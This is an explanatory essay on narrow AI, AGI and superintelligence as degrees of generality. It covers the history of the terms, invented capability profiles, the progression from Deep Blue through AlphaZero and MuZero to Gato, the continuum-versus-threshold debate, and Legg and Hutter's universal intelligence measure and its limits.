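# Narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence as degrees of generality

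## Narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence: the terms and a worked example

Narrow AI, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence are artificial intelligence (AI) systems that differ in how much they can do and how well. A narrow AI is competent at only one task or a small set of related tasks, such as playing chess. An AGI performs at roughly human level across most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ on how many tasks and which humans. A superintelligence "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", according to philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition, as quoted on AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety.

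Narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence can be seen as regions in a space with many dimensions, one for each thing a system can be good or bad at, though people often present them as three kinds of system or as three stages that AI passes through in order. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares ways of defining AGI, describes a family of definitions that take this approach, locating each system within a structured space rather than setting a single threshold.

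A task is a specific piece of work whose success someone can judge, such as winning a chess game or fixing a bug. A domain is a group of related tasks, such as mathematics or social interaction. Performance is how well a system does on a given task, usually compared with humans. Generality is the range of tasks or domains in which a system reaches a stated level of performance, so judging how general a system is requires choosing that level first. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) call performance "depth" and generality "breadth", and classify systems by both.

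A capability profile lists a system's performance level in each domain. A profile is jagged if the system performs far above human level in some domains and below it in others. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) describes contemporary AI systems in general as jagged.

### Where the names come from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, on the arms races that self-replicating factories might set off. Gubrud used the phrase for AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and can take the place of human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation. His examples range from managing a mine to planning a battle. He cared about whether the machine could replace the person, and added that it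 need not resemble a brain or be "conscious".

The people who popularized the term did not know his paper. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin on approaches to AI with broad abilities, under the working title "Real AI". In a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, he said he dropped that title because narrow AI is real AI too, in its own sense. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, dates the coinage to 2001. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, remembers it as "2002 or so".

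Gubrud's definition compares AI with humans, but the book's does not. Goertzel and Pennachin wanted a system to have some self-understanding and self-control, to solve varied problems in varied contexts, and to learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was created. So from early on, the term "artificial general intelligence" covered both replacing people and coping with variety.

"Narrow AI" was the contrasting term. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil had been pairing it with "strong AI". Goertzel and Pennachin disliked "strong", partly because its natural opposite is "weak", which seemed the wrong word for a chess computer as good as IBM's Deep Blue. Their more serious objection was that the philosopher John Searle had already given "strong AI" a different meaning.

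Searle's strong AI is the thesis that a computer program can have "a mind in exactly the same sense human beings have minds", as AISafety.info quotes him. Weak AI makes no such claim. The distinction is independent of how broad a system's abilities are. A chess program that had experiences would be narrow and strong, while a system that could do every office job but had no inner life would be general and weak. A capability profile records only what a system accomplishes, so it cannot settle which of them has a mind. Some writers still use "strong AI" to mean AGI, so it is worth checking which sense they intend.

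Goertzel had doubts about "general" as well. He wrote that no real intelligence will ever be totally general, because every real system solves some kinds of problem better than others. He still thought that some systems are more general than others. Ranking systems by generality is hard, however.

### Five domains, three systems

The systems and scores in this example are invented. Each system is scored in five domains, and each score is the percentage of that domain's tasks the system completes.

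| System | Board games | Mathematics | Programming | Navigation | Social interaction | Average | Domains above 40 | Domains above 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Even generalist | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 5 | 0 |
| Jagged system | 90 | 80 | 70 | 20 | 10 | 54 | 3 | 3 |

Which of the three systems counts as the most general depends on the threshold, even though the systems themselves stay the same. At a threshold of 40, the even generalist ranks first, with five domains above the threshold to the jagged system's three. At 60, the even generalist has no domains above the threshold, and the jagged system ranks first. At 90, only the specialist has any, so the narrowest of the three systems counts as the "most general".

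Averaging a system's scores avoids choosing a single threshold by giving equal weight to all of them, including thresholds so low that clearing them is of no use to anyone. Let *B(t)* be the number of domains in which a system scores above *t*. As *t* runs from 0 to 100, the mean value of *B(t)* is the sum of the system's scores divided by 100, which is 1 domain for the specialist, 2.25 for the even generalist and 2.7 for the jagged system. These values rank the systems in the same order as their average scores.

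It also means choosing weights for the domains. If navigation and social interaction count double, the jagged system falls to about 43, behind the even generalist's 45. An equally weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the five scores and takes the fifth root, lowers the result sharply when any one score is very low. It gives the specialist 0, the jagged system about 40 and the even generalist 45.

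Choosing the list of domains also means choosing weights. Suppose someone splits "board games" into chess, Go, shogi and draughts, and each system keeps its old board-game score in all four. The specialist now averages 50 across eight domains and overtakes the even generalist, although neither system's abilities have changed.

Dominance compares systems without weights or a threshold. One system dominates another if it is at least as good in every domain and better in at least one. None of these three systems dominates another. The specialist beats both of the others at board games and loses to them everywhere else, while the jagged system beats the even generalist in three domains and loses in two. Dominance is a partial order, which means it can rank some pairs and leave others unranked. Ranking all three systems by generality requires a threshold or an averaging rule, and the order depends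 on which one is chosen.

A fourth system scores 95 in all five domains. It dominates the even generalist and the jagged system, so no reweighting or change of threshold can put either ahead of it. It does not dominate the specialist, which scores five points higher at board games.

Definitions of superintelligence compare a system with humans rather than with other machines, but the same reasoning applies with a human champion in place of the specialist machine. If superintelligence required beating humans in every domain, a system that lost to one champion would not qualify, even if it were better at everything else. Requiring superiority in "virtually all" domains avoids this. The qualifier matters more as the domains are divided more finely, because across thousands of separate tasks, some person will probably be better at one of them. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues,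 2026) also uses "virtually all" to define artificial superintelligence, which excludes AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, because each is superhuman in only one domain.

### What a profile leaves out

A profile shows only what a system can do at one point in time. Two specialists can both score (100, 0, 0, 0, 0) today even if one could learn mathematics in a week and the other never could. On Goertzel and Pennachin's definition, that difference is a large part of generality. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) goes further and rejects human intelligence as the standard. It argues that human intelligence is itself a collection of specialised capabilities shaped by constraints and selective pressures, so "human-level generality" is a poor target. It proposes measuring how quickly a system acquires new skills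 with realistic resources.

The example also treats the five scores as independent. Someone who believes that generality has a real threshold could fairly object that one ability, such as learning from experience, might improve all the others. A system that gained it would then improve in every domain at once, and the jump would be a real change in the system, whatever the scoring rule. The arithmetic above cannot rule this out. Settling the question requires measuring how the abilities of real systems change together.

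### Regions with blurred edges

Suppose the median adult scores 50 in every domain. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system at median human level on most cognitive tasks. If "most tasks" means most of the five domains, the jagged system qualifies with three. The even generalist falls five points short in all five, so it qualifies only if "roughly" human-level is good enough. Burnell and colleagues are stricter. They divide cognition into ten faculties and hold that a system that lags behind humans in even one of them cannot match the generality of human intelligence. The jagged system falls far short of that standard because it scores only 20 and 10 in its two weakest domains. Both papers came from Google DeepMind, three months apart, and Legg is an author of both.

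Other definitions set quite different minimum requirements for AGI. According to AISafety.info, some people already apply the term to Gato, a DeepMind model that performs many different tasks. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists a definition under which an AGI must outdo the smartest humans at all human cognitive skills. A system that met that definition by a wide margin would be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, so the two categories overlap.

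The threshold for superintelligence isn't fixed either. Genewein and colleagues define a superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. They accept that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks, but not above it, would arguably also be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their AGI and their ASI. They don't insist on exact boundaries because they see intelligence as a continuum, a view inspired by a measure that averages performance over all computable tasks. But any average places systems on a single scale, and the choice of average matters when a system is much better at some tasks than others. Genewein and colleagues accept that actual systems may be uneven in this way.

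A scale with several levels is somewhat more informative than a choice between "narrow" and "general". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, argue that generality comes in degrees and propose six levels, from no ability in any domain to the entire suite of human cognitive tasks. They place AlphaGo at level 1, Waymo's self-driving car at level 2, and ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two language models that are now old, at level 3. However, some levels require "mastery" and others only successful operation, and neither is defined by a score, so the threshold problem remains. The two language models also share a level even though Kasirzadeh and Gabriel credit Claude 3.5 Sonnet with stronger reasoning.

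The regions also don't have to come in order. If the jagged system's developers raised its two weak scores to 50, its profile would be (90, 80, 70, 50, 50). It would then at least match the median adult in every domain and far exceed the median adult in three, without ever having had a profile like the even generalist's. Similarly, Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks from the start, because current models are already superhuman in many respects. If the developers instead raised the three strong scores to 100 and left navigation and social interaction unchanged, the system would become much more capable but come no closer to human level in its two weak domains.

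## From Deep Blue to Gato: how game-playing systems became less narrow

Deep Blue, the 1997 system, could only play chess. By 2022, Gato, a single neural network, attempted 604 tasks, including playing video games, captioning images and stacking blocks with a robot arm. AlphaZero and MuZero came between them. Their developers, like Gato's, described their work as "general" or "generalist", but the word meant different things. AlphaZero and MuZero are general methods for producing specialists, whereas Gato is one system that does many things, often less well than a specialist would.

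### Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997. In *Deep Blue*, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) attribute the win to several factors, including a single-chip chess search engine, massive parallelism and a complex evaluation function, which scores how good a position is. According to design slides from Hot Chips, a processor conference, the system used 30 computers with 16 chess chips each and searched an average of 200 million positions per second. The designers wanted the chip to hold every evaluation term from chess books, plus extra terms to cover the known weaknesses of computer players.

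Deep Blue thus combined the machine's speed with chess knowledge that people had supplied. Searching ahead through possible moves is a general idea, but most of what made Deep Blue strong was specific to chess, and playing another game would have required a new evaluation function. Deep Blue is a real-world counterpart of the specialist in the five-domain example.

### AlphaZero

Twenty years later, researchers at DeepMind replaced the chess books with practice. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe AlphaZero, a program that learns a board game by playing against itself. A neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move, **p**, and a number *v* that estimates the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. A search then plays out many continuations, favouring moves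 that the network rates highly and that the search has rarely tried. This gives a new set of move probabilities, **π**, which is usually better than the network's own. Once the game has ended with result *z*, training adjusts the network's weights *θ* to reduce

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖*θ*‖²

The first term penalizes wrong predictions of the result, the second penalizes move probabilities that differ from those of the search, and the third keeps the weights small. The network gradually learns to approximate the search's move probabilities without searching, and a better network makes the next search stronger.

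AlphaZero still had some knowledge built in. It used the complete rules to simulate moves and recognize the end of a game. The network's structure matched the grid of the board, and the developers used the typical number of legal moves to set how much the program explored at random. It had no opening book or piece values. Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm, network architecture and settings for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, except for the exploration setting.

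The final results are in Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), *AlphaZero*. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program with hand-crafted position evaluation, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6. It won 91.2% of its games against the shogi program Elmo and 61% against AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's earlier Go program. Training took about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go. These times are short partly because of the hardware. In the 2017 experiments, 5,000 specialised processors generated the practice games, including 44 million for chess.

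*Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, calls AlphaZero the first demonstration that a program can be "general *and* strong". That is true of the method, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, so each trained copy of AlphaZero plays only one game, as Deep Blue did. The chess network cannot process a Go position because its input is an 8×8 board described by 119 layers of information, while the Go network's input is a 19×19 board described by 17.

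### MuZero

AlphaZero's search needed the rules of the game to work out the position after a move, list the legal moves and detect the end of the game. MuZero learns a substitute for the rules in all three tasks. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes the three learned functions that make up the system. The first turns what the system has observed so far into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward. The third takes a hidden state and predicts which moves are good and how the game will turn out. The search runs entirely on these predictions. The hidden state need not resemble a real board, as long as it leads to accurate predictions of rewards, results and good moves.

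MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, although it was still given the legal moves in the current position. It also played 57 Atari video games, where the input is an image and players can score at any time. The researchers adjusted MuZero for each family of games. For example, it ran 800 simulated continuations per move in board games and 50 in Atari, and it used a different loss function for rewards. They did not address games with hidden information, such as poker.

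The Atari results also show that a high average can conceal poor results in individual games. Schrittwieser and colleagues put scores on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester's score. MuZero's median across the 57 games was 2,041%, and its mean was 4,999%, raised in part by a score of more than 28,000% in Time Pilot. It still fell below the human score in six games. In Montezuma's Revenge it scored zero, against 4,753 points for the human, and in Skiing and Solaris it did worse than random play.

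### Gato

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) introduced Gato, a single network of about 1.2 billion parameters that used the same weights for every task. The researchers converted all of its data into tokens, the numbered units that language models process. Text became word fragments, images became small patches, button presses became integers, and each force on a robot's joints became one of 1,024 values. Gato then learned to predict the next piece of text or the next action in a sequence. At test time, it usually received a demonstration first to indicate which task to perform.

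Gato learned the simulated tasks by imitating specialist agents, most of which had learned a single environment by trial and error. It uses one set of weights for all its tasks, but other systems had to solve the simulated ones first. This step differs from the one between AlphaZero and MuZero, which removed something that people had supplied.

Reed and colleagues scored Gato on each task from 0% for random play to 100% for the specialist whose data it had learned from. It scored above 50% on more than 450 of 604 tasks. The 604 seem to include eight collections of text and images, which have no such specialist, but Gato passed 50% on about three quarters of the tasks whether or not those eight are counted.

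The number 604 overstates Gato's range somewhat. Of the 596 control tasks, 254 come from DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D environments, and another 110 are versions of one suite of simulated movement problems. As in the five-domain example, dividing one domain into many tasks makes a system look broader. Gato was also weak at some tasks. Reed and colleagues call its dialogue and image captioning "rudimentary", and its answers in conversation were often superficial or wrong.

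### Breadth of a method and breadth of a trained system

| System | What people supplied | What it learned | Tasks tested with the method | Tasks for one trained system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Rules, search, chess evaluation | Very little | 1 | 1 |
| AlphaZero | Rules, search, board encoding | Evaluation and choice of moves | 3 | 1 |
| MuZero | Search, legal moves in the current position | The above, plus a model of the game | 60 | 1 |
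| Gato | Token format, demonstrations from specialists | To imitate the demonstrations | 604 | 604 |

A method's breadth is the range of tasks for which it can train a good system, while a trained system's breadth is the range of tasks that one set of weights can do. Between Deep Blue and MuZero, the breadth of the method rose from 1 task to 60, but the breadth of each trained system stayed at 1. Reed and colleagues draw this distinction, and note that using one design with different weights for each task was much more common than using the same weights for all tasks, as they did.

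The breadth of a method indicates how much work it would take to automate a new task, while the breadth of a trained system indicates what that system could do with an unfamiliar problem without retraining. A company with a broad method could also train a hundred specialist systems and put them behind one interface, and a user might not be able to tell them from a single general system.

Gato gained breadth but lost performance. Reed and colleagues measured the loss by training a second network, with the same architecture and size, on 51 Atari games and nothing else. This network beat the average human in 44 of the games, while Gato reached the average human score in 23. In the seven games where the Atari-only network did not beat the average human, the specialists that produced its training data also scored below that level.

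Gato's breadth hurt its performance more on some tasks than on others. At stacking blocks of unfamiliar shapes with a real robot arm, it was about as good as a system trained only for stacking. Reed and colleagues also suggest that a larger Gato would have done better, since performance improved steadily across the three network sizes they tried. They kept it small so that it could control a real robot without delay. Neither Gato nor the Atari-only network is better at everything, so which one is better overall depends on how much someone cares about Atari.

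Language models widened the range further, because a user can describe a new task in ordinary words and the same model will attempt it without retraining. These models can write code, poetry and mathematics, although even current ones produce uneven results.

### The argument for a continuum

On this evidence, narrow and general AI seem to be two ends of a continuum. AlphaZero is a more generic version of AlphaGo Zero, and MuZero is AlphaZero's search with a learned model in place of the rules. Each change removed one restriction. If narrow and general AI were different in kind, there should be a point in the series where systems switched from one to the other, but it is hard to find a good candidate. AlphaZero's method learned three games, but each copy plays only one. Gato performs hundreds of tasks, but falls below half of specialist level on roughly a quarter of them.

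Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, observe in *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025) that there was no exact day on which AIs started playing human-level chess, but they had passed that level by the time they could decisively beat the world champion. *The Universality Misconception in AI* (2025), a blog post, applies a similar idea to intelligence as a whole. It places chess engines at one end of a spectrum and an idealized system that could explain anything at the other, with humans high on the spectrum but below the idealized system.

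The series is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Choosing four systems because they can be put in order guarantees an orderly series. Gato's design comes from language models, so it is not really a descendant of MuZero. More importantly, small steps between neighbouring systems do not rule out a difference in kind further along. All four systems are a long way from doing everything a person can do, and this history would look the same if there were a threshold beyond them.

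### The argument for a threshold

David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford, thinks that there is such a threshold and that work on AI has not been approaching it. The recorded talk *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* includes the claim that "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI". This follows from his view of people. According to *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a post about his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he holds that humans are "universal explainers", able to explain anything that can be explained, and that a true AI would be one too. On this view there is no halfway stage, because something that can explain only certain kinds of thing is not a universal explainer, however many kinds there are.

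*The Universality Misconception in AI*, which disagrees with Deutsch, summarises him as claiming that "some" and "many" capabilities both round down to zero compared with universality. This is right in one mathematical sense. If the number of possible problems is infinite, any finite list covers zero percent of them, so Deep Blue's one task and Gato's 604 are equally far from covering everything. But a person also solves only a finite number of problems in a lifetime. The comparison favours people only if it is about what they could explain with unlimited time, which no test of actual performance measures.

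Being able to solve infinitely many problems does not quite make a system general either. *AGI isn't close*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that takes a position like Deutsch's, says that AI can solve a finite set of problems, while people and AGI could solve infinitely many. But a program that adds whole numbers can also solve infinitely many problems, given enough memory, and it is about as narrow as a program can be. Deutsch's claim requires the stronger idea of covering every *kind* of problem, including kinds that nobody has thought of yet.

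It is hard to know whether humans meet that standard. A commenter on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* points out that if there were something humans could not think of, they would not notice. A more ordinary problem is that many people cannot do certain intellectual tasks. When this came up on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Deutsch replied that if 24% of the population cannot do something, the cause must be software rather than hardware, meaning that their brains could do it but they have not acquired the necessary ideas.

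That may be true, but it makes the theory difficult to test. If a person's failure does not count against universality, a machine's failure should not either, and a long list of successes does not establish it. Deutsch seems to accept something like this. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he thinks nobody can test for AGI the way they test a piece of software. He sees human thinking as primarily about choosing motivations, and the goal of a benchmark is normally fixed in advance.

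Yudkowsky and Soares write that a "spark of generality" separates humans from chimpanzees and lets humans build rockets and cities. Unlike Deutsch, they accept that generality comes in degrees below that point. They call ChatGPT more general than the AIs before it. In 2025 they guessed that GPT-5 was still less general at reasoning than a human child, because it might rely on a huge number of memorized shallow patterns where a child would use something deeper.

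They do not claim to know what the spark is. Human brains are broadly similar to chimpanzee brains but three to four times larger, so more scale might be enough. Or the design behind ChatGPT might lack an important component, and supplying it might take one new idea or four. More scale would fit a continuum in how the systems work, even if the consequences are dramatic, while a missing component is closer to a threshold.

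The comparison with chimpanzees shows that a fairly small biological change can have enormous consequences, but it is less clear that it shows a jump in individual ability. People build rockets together, using knowledge that others accumulated over centuries. A moderate improvement in the ability to learn from others could compound over many generations into a very large difference in what a species achieves.

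### Sharp changes and gradual scores

The two views conflict less than they appear to, because one is mainly about how a system works and the other is mainly about what it can do. A sharp change in how a system works can produce a gradual change in what it can do. For example, a machine that can store and follow any program is different in kind from a pocket calculator, however many functions the calculator has. But a new computer with no software does less than the calculator, and the range of tasks it can do grows slowly as people write programs for it. If someone built a universal explainer, it might likewise start with fewer skills than Gato and pick them up one at a time.

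Gradual improvement can also look like a sudden jump. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, each step succeeds independently with the same probability, and any error ruins the result. At 90% reliability per step, the system completes the task 12% of the time. At 95% the figure is 36%, and at 99% it is 82%. Someone who counts a task as "done" above a 50% success rate would see a new ability appear suddenly. So neither a jump in scores nor smooth progress proves whether there is a threshold in the mechanism.

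A better place to look for a threshold is in how quickly a system learns tasks it was not trained on. Reed and colleagues offer a little evidence about this. They kept four tasks out of the training data for a smaller version of Gato, then gave it a limited number of demonstrations of each. On two of them, balancing a pole and a simulated assembly task, pretraining on all the remaining data gave the best results. On a navigation task, pretraining on other tasks from the same environment was enough. On the Atari game Boxing, a network with no pretraining did better than any of the pretrained ones.

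They also taught the full-size Gato to stack a blue block on a green one, although its earlier robot data had shown only red on blue. After 500 demonstrations on the real robot and some additional simulated ones, it succeeded 60% of the time. A baseline trained from scratch on the blue-on-green data succeeded once in 200 attempts. Broad training therefore made some new tasks much easier to learn, mostly ones that resembled the old tasks, as we would expect if generality is a continuum. Deutsch could reply that all these experiments supplied the goal and a demonstration of how to reach it, so none tested whether Gato could find a problem and explain it for itself.

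## Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence: one number for all environments

Counting the tasks a system can do, as Gato's developers did, gives a number that depends on who chose the tasks. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) avoids this by including every environment that a computer could simulate. Shane Legg had proposed the name "artificial general intelligence" a few years earlier, and Marcus Hutter had developed a mathematical theory of an ideal learning agent. Their formula gives any agent a single score, whether it is a person, a chess computer or a program that acts at random. The score is an average over all computable tasks, and this kind of average inspired Genewein and colleagues to treat intelligence as a continuum.

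### The formula

Legg and Hutter start from an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formula turns each part of that phrase into mathematics:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) · *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every *μ* in *E*

Here *π* is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. An environment, *μ*, is a rule that takes the same history and gives probabilities for what the agent will observe next and how much reward it will receive. In a chess environment, the observations could be board positions and the reward could be 1 for a win. *E* is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, so it lies between 0 and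 1. *K*(*μ*) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The term 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the environment's weight, and each extra bit of program halves it. There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the data is the best. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits those numbers and gives 58 next. With these weights, agents that prefer simple explanations do well on average.

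*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by performance across many environments, but rejects using Occam's razor to decide which environments matter most. Occam's razor is a rule for forming beliefs, and using it to rank environments by importance requires a further argument.

An environment's complexity is also different from its difficulty. An environment could have very complicated dynamics, and therefore a tiny weight, but still give every agent the full reward whatever it does.

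Deep Blue gets a very low score on this measure because it does well in only one environment, chess, which has a small weight. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic learner that keeps a table of how well each action has worked after each observation, takes the best action 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. They point out that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

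Legg and Hutter also describe an environment that gives a reward only when the agent's action differs from its previous one. The basic learner misses this pattern because its table leaves out its own past actions, but a version that remembers the last two steps learns it. The score therefore reflects the ability to learn, which a capability profile leaves out. It does not reflect how much computation the agent uses, and they accept that an impossibly large table of precomputed answers would score as well as a clever algorithm that behaved the same way.

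### A worked example with three environments

Suppose there are only three environments, with *K* values of 1, 2 and 3. A specialist earns the full reward in the first and nothing in the others, while an even agent earns half the reward everywhere.

| Environment | *K* | Weight | Specialist's reward | Even agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
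| C | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Universal intelligence | | | 0.5 | 0.4375 |

The specialist wins because the one environment it can handle carries more than half of the total weight. Reversing the *K* values, so that A has the longest program and C the shortest, puts the even agent well ahead, although neither agent has changed. The specialist's score falls to 0.125, while the even agent still scores 0.4375.

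### Dependence on the reference machine

Choosing a different programming language could reverse the *K* values, because the length of a program depends on the language. A language with a built-in command for chess, for example, would make chess very simple. Legg and Hutter call the computer that runs the programs the reference machine. Formally, it is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program.

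The choice of language can change *K* only by a limited amount. If a translator from one language to another takes *c* bits, switching languages lengthens the shortest program by at most *c* bits. This matters little for a very long program, where *c* is a small fraction of the total, but it matters more here because short programs get most of the weight. A two-bit change multiplies or divides a weight by four, which was enough to reverse the ranking in the example. A 100-bit translator could change a weight by a factor of up to 2^100, or about 10^30.

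Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the reference machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows how large the effect can be without that restriction. They study AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, which gives each environment its weight 2^(−*K*), updates those weights as evidence comes in, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. AIXI gets the highest possible universal intelligence when the score uses the same weights as the agent.

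Their main construction begins with any fixed way of behaving that a computer could follow, such as always doing nothing. They then add a great deal of weight to an environment that acts normally while the agent sticks to this behaviour but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. As long as AIXI sticks to the behaviour, it sees no evidence against being in this environment, so it never learns whether deviating would really end its rewards.

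In one version, AIXI assigns a probability of about 91% to the threatening environment and 9% to the ordinary ones. Deviating gives no reward in the threatening environment and at most 1 in the ordinary ones, so its expected value is at most about 0.09. AIXI therefore conforms whenever the expected value of conforming is above 0.1. Leike and Hutter can use this method to make AIXI imitate very bad behaviour, so that it scores close to the minimum under ordinary weights. If the score itself uses the rigged weights, the imitated behaviour scores close to the maximum, because the best possible agent does nearly the same thing.

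Leike and Hutter conclude that universal intelligence is "entirely subjective". That is true if any universal machine is allowed, but the machines in their proofs are contrived. One makes all agents equally good over a fixed lifetime, and they call it unnatural because its shortest program has to be longer than that lifetime. A principled way to choose a natural machine would answer much of the objection. Legg and Hutter knew of no elegant way to do so in 2007, and Leike and Hutter saw no prospect of one in 2015.

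*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also says that a bad choice of weights can prevent AIXI from ever settling on the best actions, and that extra exploration can help. Exploration improves the agent because an agent that sometimes deviates will find out whether the threat was real, but it doesn't determine which weights the score should use.

### Why nobody can calculate the score

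Even with an agreed reference machine, nobody could calculate Υ exactly, because no program can work out *K* for every environment. Finding the shortest program that describes an environment would require ruling out all the shorter ones, but some of those run forever, and no general method can identify which. Any program known to describe the environment shows that *K* is no larger than that program's length, but a shorter one may exist. If the shortest known program for environment A had three bits and someone found a one-bit program, the estimate of the specialist's score would rise from 0.125 to 0.5.

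Legg and Hutter reply that a definition does not have to be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, although no set of tests can check for every regularity. If they had defined randomness as passing a particular set of tests, someone could build a patterned sequence that passed them all. Similarly, if intelligence were defined as a high score on a fixed benchmark, someone could build a system that scored well without being intelligent.

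A practical test could sample environments and replace *K* with a measure that is computable because it also counts a program's running time. José Hernández-Orallo had already done this for sequence puzzles in his C-Test. On his scale, continuing the sequence a, d, g, j with m has a complexity of 9, and harder items score higher. The test-taker predicts the next letter in some items and fills in a missing one in others. But nothing the test-taker does changes what comes next, so the test does not cover planning or exploration. Legg and Veness (2011) attempted a version of the full measure in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They describe Υ as only asymptotically computable, which means that a calculation can approach the true value without anyone knowing how close it has come.

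### No free lunch

Wolpert and Macready's "no free lunch" theorem of 1997 shows that methods can't be ranked by counting every problem equally, so equal weights don't avoid the argument about weights. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) gives the version for learning, which is that every learning algorithm has the same expected error when averaged uniformly over all possible targets.

For example, a forecaster might see the first two bits of a three-bit sequence and guess the third. Of the eight possible sequences, the rule "repeat the last bit" is right for 000, 011, 100 and 111, and the rule "switch" is right for the other four. Every other rule also gets four right, because each two-bit opening has two possible continuations and any rule predicts only one of them.

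Now suppose that 000 and 111 each have a quarter of the weight and the other six sequences share the remaining half equally. "Repeat" is now right two thirds of the time and "switch" one third. "Repeat" is better only because the two sequences whose digits always repeat have more weight than the others.

As Legg and Hutter point out, the theorem does not refute universal intelligence, because their weights are not uniform. It does mean that the measure depends essentially on those weights. A claim that one system is more general than another usually needs a distribution of tasks, meaning a set of tasks with a weight for each. The exception is when one system dominates the other. In the three-environment example, an agent with rewards of (1, 0.5, 0.5) would beat both the specialist and the even agent under any set of positive weights.

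*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* cites the theorem against any definition of AGI that covers everything computable, and lists Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible. It adds that a system spreading finite energy over infinitely many tasks has a share for each that approaches zero. This is a weak objection to the formula. Legg and Hutter's weights have a finite total, so some finite, though perhaps enormous, set of environments carries 99% of the total weight, and an agent can score well without being good at everything. Energy also doesn't divide between tasks when one skill serves many, just as a program that adds whole numbers needs no separate training for each sum.

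### Separating capability from generality

Υ combines how much an agent can do with how evenly it does so across environments, so a specialist and an agent that performs evenly can get similar scores. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, measure the two separately. Because any agent with limited resources fails once tasks get hard enough, they treat generality as comprehensive success up to a level of difficulty. A general agent succeeds at nearly every task below that level, while a less general one fails some easy tasks and passes some hard ones.

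An earlier paper on the idea, *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018), groups tasks by difficulty and measures how much an agent's results vary within each group. Low variance means high generality. In this invented example, each group has ten tasks, and the total number solved is a rough measure of capability.

| Agent | Easy tasks solved | Medium | Hard | Total | Average variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
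| Steady | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Patchy | 10 | 6 | 4 | 20 | 0.16 |
| Weak but steady | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The steady and patchy agents are equally capable, but the steady one is more general. The weak agent is as general as the steady one but much less capable. When two agents are both perfectly general, the more capable one dominates the other, as the steady agent dominates the weak one here. An agent that fails every task also has zero variance, so a high generality score means little without the capability score.

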